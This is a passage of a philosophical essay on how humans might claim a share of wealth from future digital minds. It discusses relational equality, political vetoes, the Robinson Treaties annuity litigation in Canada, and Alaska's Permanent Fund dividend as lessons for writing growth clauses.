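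A society could address the complaint about positional goods without giving humans a share of everything. It could cap what either side spends on a lawsuit, or charge digital minds for spending whose main effect is to outbid humans, as Frank's argument suggests. It could also guarantee humans advocates as capable as their opponents', though the guarantee would have to rise with what digital minds could afford. None of these measures depends on who owns the planets around another star. The complaint covers the things that humans and digital minds compete for, which do not yet include distant planets.

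### Standing without envy

Someone can suffer from a low position without envying anybody or being outbid. Suppose a family lives in a fine cottage on a rich landowner's estate. They have everything they need and don't want his money, but they laugh at his jokes and never vote against him, because he could evict them. They might say in a survey that they are very satisfied.

Relational egalitarians object to this arrangement. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, not to compensate them for bad luck. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives several reasons to object to inequality, including stigma, control over other people's lives and the corruption of fair institutions. Martin O'Neill, a British political philosopher, adds servility and damage to self-respect, and holds that inequality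 is bad because of such effects. He thinks large material inequalities tend to produce them because of deep facts about human societies.

Rondel takes a similar view and explains the connection using the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a dominant good, one that lets its owners command many other goods. Relational egalitarians care that money influences elections and newspapers, but not that it buys Persian carpets and Swiss watches.

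This link might not hold between humans and digital minds. Contempt for the poor may be a product of human psychology, and developers might create rich digital minds that felt none. That would remove much of the stigma but not the domination, since even a kind landowner can evict a family. Digital minds might also dominate humans without being richer. If they were much better at argument and planning, equal wealth would not give humans equal influence.

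Relational equality therefore gives humans less claim to the surplus than it first seems to. On resources, Anderson asks only that people have enough to take part in society as equals. Above that threshold, she accepts inequality as long as nobody can turn it into a hierarchy. If digital minds owned a thousand galaxies that gave them no power over humans, she would have no evident reason to object, and neither would Axelsen and Nielsen, though Temkin would still have one.

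Relational equality also rules out some remedies that would be adequate if envy were the only problem. The Norwegian results suggest that humans might be happier if they could not see what digital minds owned. A government could make ownership records secret and perhaps spare people some distress, but people would also be less able to find out who was buying influence. Someone who cares about standing should therefore reject secrecy, even if it would make people happier.

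### Political guarantees

If standing is what matters, political rights may protect it better than property does. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. They found that the association between income rank and well-being was about 80% smaller in the countries with the most civic engagement than elsewhere. Perhaps people who take part in public life have other sources of status. But countries with high civic engagement differ from others in many ways, so this finding does not show that civic engagement would cancel most of the effect of living beside digital billionaires.

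If humans were a small minority, a veto would protect them better than equal votes, and it could be limited to decisions about human bodies, settlements and families. Such a veto is less demeaning to the majority than the aristocrats' second vote in Axelsen and Nielsen's example, because it protects a minority without putting it in charge of everyone else. Reciprocity would require the same veto for a digital minority in a mostly human world, for instance over changes to its members' code.

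Digital minds might argue that humans can't understand the decisions of an advanced economy and so should have no vote on them. Frankfurt thinks that equal treatment has no value of its own and that people are owed respect, meaning treatment that responds to the relevant facts about them. On this view, excluding humans from a decision about a reactor's design would not be disrespectful if they really could not follow it. Axelsen and Nielsen allow that a justification based on knowledge might make unequal votes less insulting, but they still find something inherently demeaning in them.

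Perhaps expertise can justify letting digital minds decide how to build a reactor, but not whether to build it next to a human town, because people don't need to understand the engineering to know what they are willing to live beside. This division would leave humans with a say where their own lives are at stake, although a capable majority could still frame the options so that humans always chose what it wanted.

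Political guarantees also depend on material resources, since a human assembly needs offices, advisers, reliable information and its own computing power. Like the budget for treaty bots, some of its funding would have to rise as digital minds grew richer, because the value of advice depends on how good the other side's advisers are.

The form of the payment matters too, because members of an assembly that digital minds could defund might behave like the family in the cottage. An allowance that a digital majority grants each year tends to make humans grateful and cautious. Humans with the same income from human-owned property could therefore feel free to complain when those living on the allowance would not.

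## Historical settlements that gave a payment or a share

Richer and more powerful parties have long paid annual allowances to weaker ones, and some of these payments have lasted long enough to show what happens as the payer grows richer. In 1850 the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people of the upper Great Lakes, signed treaties exchanging most of their land for an annual allowance. Since 1982 the state of Alaska has paid its residents an annual allowance from its oil wealth. Both payers promised more than a fixed sum, and both later departed from that promise.

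### The Robinson Treaties

In 1845 the colonial government of Canada began licensing mines north of Lakes Huron and Superior without a treaty with the Anishinaabe who lived there. The Anishinaabe demanded compensation, and in 1849 about a hundred of them protested at a mine. The government then sent William Benjamin Robinson to acquire the whole territory, with instructions to keep the initial payment as small as possible. Justice Mahmud Jamal recounts this history in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

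The territory covered more than 100,000 square kilometres. Robinson made one treaty with the Lake Huron Anishinaabe and another with those of Lake Superior. Each group received £2,000 at once and an annuity, a yearly payment that was to last forever. The annuities came to about $1.70 a head for the Huron group and $1.60 for the Superior group, while other treaties of the period paid about $10. The Anishinaabe also kept small reserves and the right to hunt and fish, except where the government later sold or leased the land. Chief Shingwaukonse repeatedly asked for the usual $10. Robinson refused, and told the Huron chiefs that those who did not sign would get nothing.

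Instead of a higher sum, Robinson offered a clause that tied the annuity to the land's revenue. The government would raise the annuity "from time to time" if the territory produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". But no individual would receive more than £1 a year, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". Government commissioners had called the land "vast but sterile", so the promise seemed likely to cost little. A promise to give humans part of the income from star systems that nobody had reached would cost just as little to make.

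Mining and other industries later brought the government enormous revenue. In 1875, after years of petitions from the chiefs, it raised the annuity to $4, and it has not raised it since. The chiefs also won arrears for the years before 1875, but Canada, Ontario and Quebec argued over who should pay them, and payments began only in 1903. Evidence at trial suggested that the two treaties had about 43,500 beneficiaries in 2017. At $4 each, the governments owed them a total of roughly $174,000 a year for land that includes the cities of Sudbury and Thunder Bay.

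### What the courts decided

The Superior group sued in 2001 and the Huron group in 2014. The trial judge, Patricia Hennessy, decided that the $4 limit applied only to what each individual received. On her reading, the Crown (the federal and provincial governments) had to keep raising the collective annuity to reflect a "fair share" of its net revenue from the land.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that there was only one annuity, that the Crown had to raise it to $4 when it could afford to, and that any increase above $4 was at the Crown's discretion. Jamal thought it unlikely that a nearly bankrupt province would have promised an unlimited share. He also found nothing about a fair share in the treaties or the historical records, as the phrase had come from the lawyers.

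However, the court concluded that the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase, and must decide "liberally" and "justly", subject to review by judges. Elder Rita Corbiere, who translated the treaties into the Anishinaabe language, had testified that her people would have expected the Queen to be generous, as they expected their own leaders to be. Ontario argued that it only had to think about an increase. Jamal replied that after almost 150 years of neglect the Crown had "lost the moral authority" to say "trust us".

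The Crown therefore owed compensation for the past, but the court did not set the amount. Jamal reasoned that the Anishinaabe had entered an alliance of equals, and that a sum calculated by a judge would not renew it. He ordered negotiations and said that if they failed, the Crown must set an amount itself within six months.

The Huron group had already settled for $10 billion. According to Hennessy's decision in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Canada and Ontario offered the Superior group $3 billion in total, the group asked for $35.7 billion, and in January 2025 the governments set the figure at $3.6 billion. Hennessy upheld that amount as one of a range of honourable results. CP24 (2026) reports that the Superior group's sum is smaller because the group has fewer people and the minerals on its land are worth less. Based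 on 2017 population figures, the payments come to about $334,000 for each Huron beneficiary and $266,000 for each Superior one.

At trial, the Superior group had claimed about $126 billion, 35 times what it received. The treaty had no formula that could have narrowed the gap. Canada still pays the $4 annuity while it works out a process for updating the amount, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers.

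### Treaties without a growth clause

Many First Nations have annuities with no growth clause. Prince Albert Daily Herald's *LLRIB says it will pursue ‘all legal action and political avenues necessary’* (2026) reports on the Lac La Ronge Indian Band, whose members receive $5 a year under Treaty 6, an amount unchanged since 1876. In March 2026 Canada rejected the band's claim for an increase because the treaty does not provide for one. Other cases are before the courts, and the band's chief points out that Canada has settled annuity claims with some First Nations under Treaty 8. First Nations can therefore get compensation without a growth clause, but the lack of one made it easier for Canada to refuse the band's claim.

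According to the newspaper, $5 in 1914 would be worth $139.50 in 2026. At that ratio, a $4 annuity tied to prices would now pay about $112 a year. The annuity would have kept its buying power, but the Anishinaabe would still have received no share of the wealth from the mines.

Enforcing a growth clause can also be expensive. The Huron group's lawyers initially received $510 million, a larger sum than 15 of the 21 First Nations in the settlement got. A judge later cut the fee to $23 million, as Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable* reports.

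### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaskan voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 that created a fund to save part of the state's oil income. The first deposit was $734,000. By the end of 2025 the fund held $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages it.

From 1982, the state calculated the annual dividend by adding up the fund's net income over the previous five years, taking 21% of the total and dividing half of that equally among residents. Alaskans had a share in the fund's earnings, but not in the growth of Alaska's whole economy. As with a tax-funded basic income, each person's dividend shrank if the number of recipients grew faster than the earnings.

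The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend during a severe budget shortfall (Must Read Alaska, *Politicized?*). The legislature has negotiated the amount ever since. The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). In 2017 the formula would have paid about $2,350 (Alaska Public Media, 2017), but residents received roughly half that.

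The table gives recent payments, as reported by the Juneau Empire, Fortune (2025) and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Payment to each resident | Election year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284, including energy relief | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702, including energy relief | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief | Yes |

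In both 2023 and 2025 the governor proposed a dividend of about $3,900 per person, the amount set by the formula. A family of four would have received about $15,600 in 2025 instead of $4,000. But the fund also pays for 50% to 60% of the state's operations in an ordinary year, so a larger dividend would mean higher taxes or less money for schools. The Juneau Empire reported that in 2025 the legislature's analysts expected a deficit of nearly $500 million if the state paid both a medium-sized dividend and a proposed increase in school funding.

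The Alaska Senate tried to settle the dispute in 2023 with a new dividend formula. It would have paid about $1,300, and more if the state raised $1.3 billion in new revenue and built up its savings, according to The Alaska Current's *Senate passes new PFD formula, hoping to break through gridlock* (2023). The bill never became law.

Cutting an equal dividend works like taxing everyone the same amount, so it takes a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Casal complains that a pure sufficientarian cannot object to this kind of regressive tax as long as everyone still has enough.

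The fund has fared much better than the dividend. The state constitution lets legislators spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Only an ordinary law protects the dividend, and even the deposits that protect the principal against inflation depend on a yearly appropriation. Alaskans still own a growing asset together, but they have no secure individual claim to its earnings. Legislators probably keep paying a dividend partly because they face elections.

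### Writing a clause that follows growth

Under the Robinson clause, the annuity rose only if the government noticed its own prosperity and acted on it, so neglect saved the government money. A treaty promising humans part of a digital majority's growing wealth could instead raise the payment automatically each year unless the payer convinced an independent court that it could not afford the increase. But an automatic increase protects the recipients only if the payer cannot repeal it alone. Alaska's legislature, for example, set aside an automatic formula when money was short.

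How growth is measured also matters. "Without incurring loss" refers to what remains after costs, and an appeal court in the Robinson case held that those costs could include the Crown's spending on infrastructure and public institutions. Digital minds that reinvested everything in new factories could report no surplus for centuries while their wealth multiplied. A share of gross output would be harder to avoid paying, though humans would still need some way to check the figures.

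Compensation for late payment may not make up for the loss when growth is fast. The Superior group waited about 24 years from its lawsuit to its payment. If an economy grew by 25% a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, it would be about 265 times larger after 25 years. A payment to humans that arrived 25 years late with 5% annual interest would be only 3.4 times larger. Humans would then have little more than 1% of what they would have had if they had been paid on time and invested the money at the economy's growth rate. A treaty could set interest at that rate, which would also remove the payer's reason to delay.

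The Supreme Court told the Crown to consider, among other things, the needs of everyone else in Ontario and Canada when setting the compensation. This is reasonable in a country where people have broadly similar needs. If the same instruction covered a trillion digital minds, some of whom did not have enough, it could reduce the human payment to almost nothing. Humans would do better to negotiate a specific percentage as well as a floor while they still have bargaining power.

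The courts held both governments to their promise to the Anishinaabe, though very late. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, which let the courts do this even though the Anishinaabe had little political or economic power over either government. A human minority would need judges, or treaty bots, that the majority could not replace or defund.

### Where the cases differ from a human minority

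The Anishinaabe had prior claims to the territory, and the treaties were part of a longer history of governments dispossessing Indigenous peoples and trying to assimilate them. Corbiere testified that her language had no word for "title", and the trial judge noted that the Anishinaabe had no concept of giving up land permanently. The phrase "ceded land" may therefore describe only the government's understanding of the exchange. Humans could make a comparable prior claim to their homes on Earth, but hardly to galaxies that no human has visited.

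The Anishinaabe lost more than a share in growth. The Supreme Court notes that some of their communities have had substandard housing and unsafe drinking water. A pure sufficientarian, who cares only whether everyone has enough, can therefore condemn their treatment without objecting to inequality above that threshold. The case would test this view better if every beneficiary had been comfortable while the governments kept the revenue from the mines.

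Most First Nations people living on reserves could not vote in Canadian federal elections until 1960. Alaskans, by contrast, elect the legislature that cuts their dividend, and they use the schools and roads that the savings pay for. Humans in a world of digital minds might be able to vote but always be outvoted, and a legislature that cut their payment could spend all the savings on others. Alaska's dividend formula lasted 34 years under much better conditions than those.

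Neither case can show how often such arrangements fail, because broken promises produce judgments and newspaper reports, while a payment that kept pace with growth might leave little trace outside official accounts. The cases also can't establish what humans would be owed. The Canadian court enforced a promise between two parties and refused to read a "fair share" into the text. Humans who signed no agreement before digital minds outgrew them would have no promise for a court to enforce.
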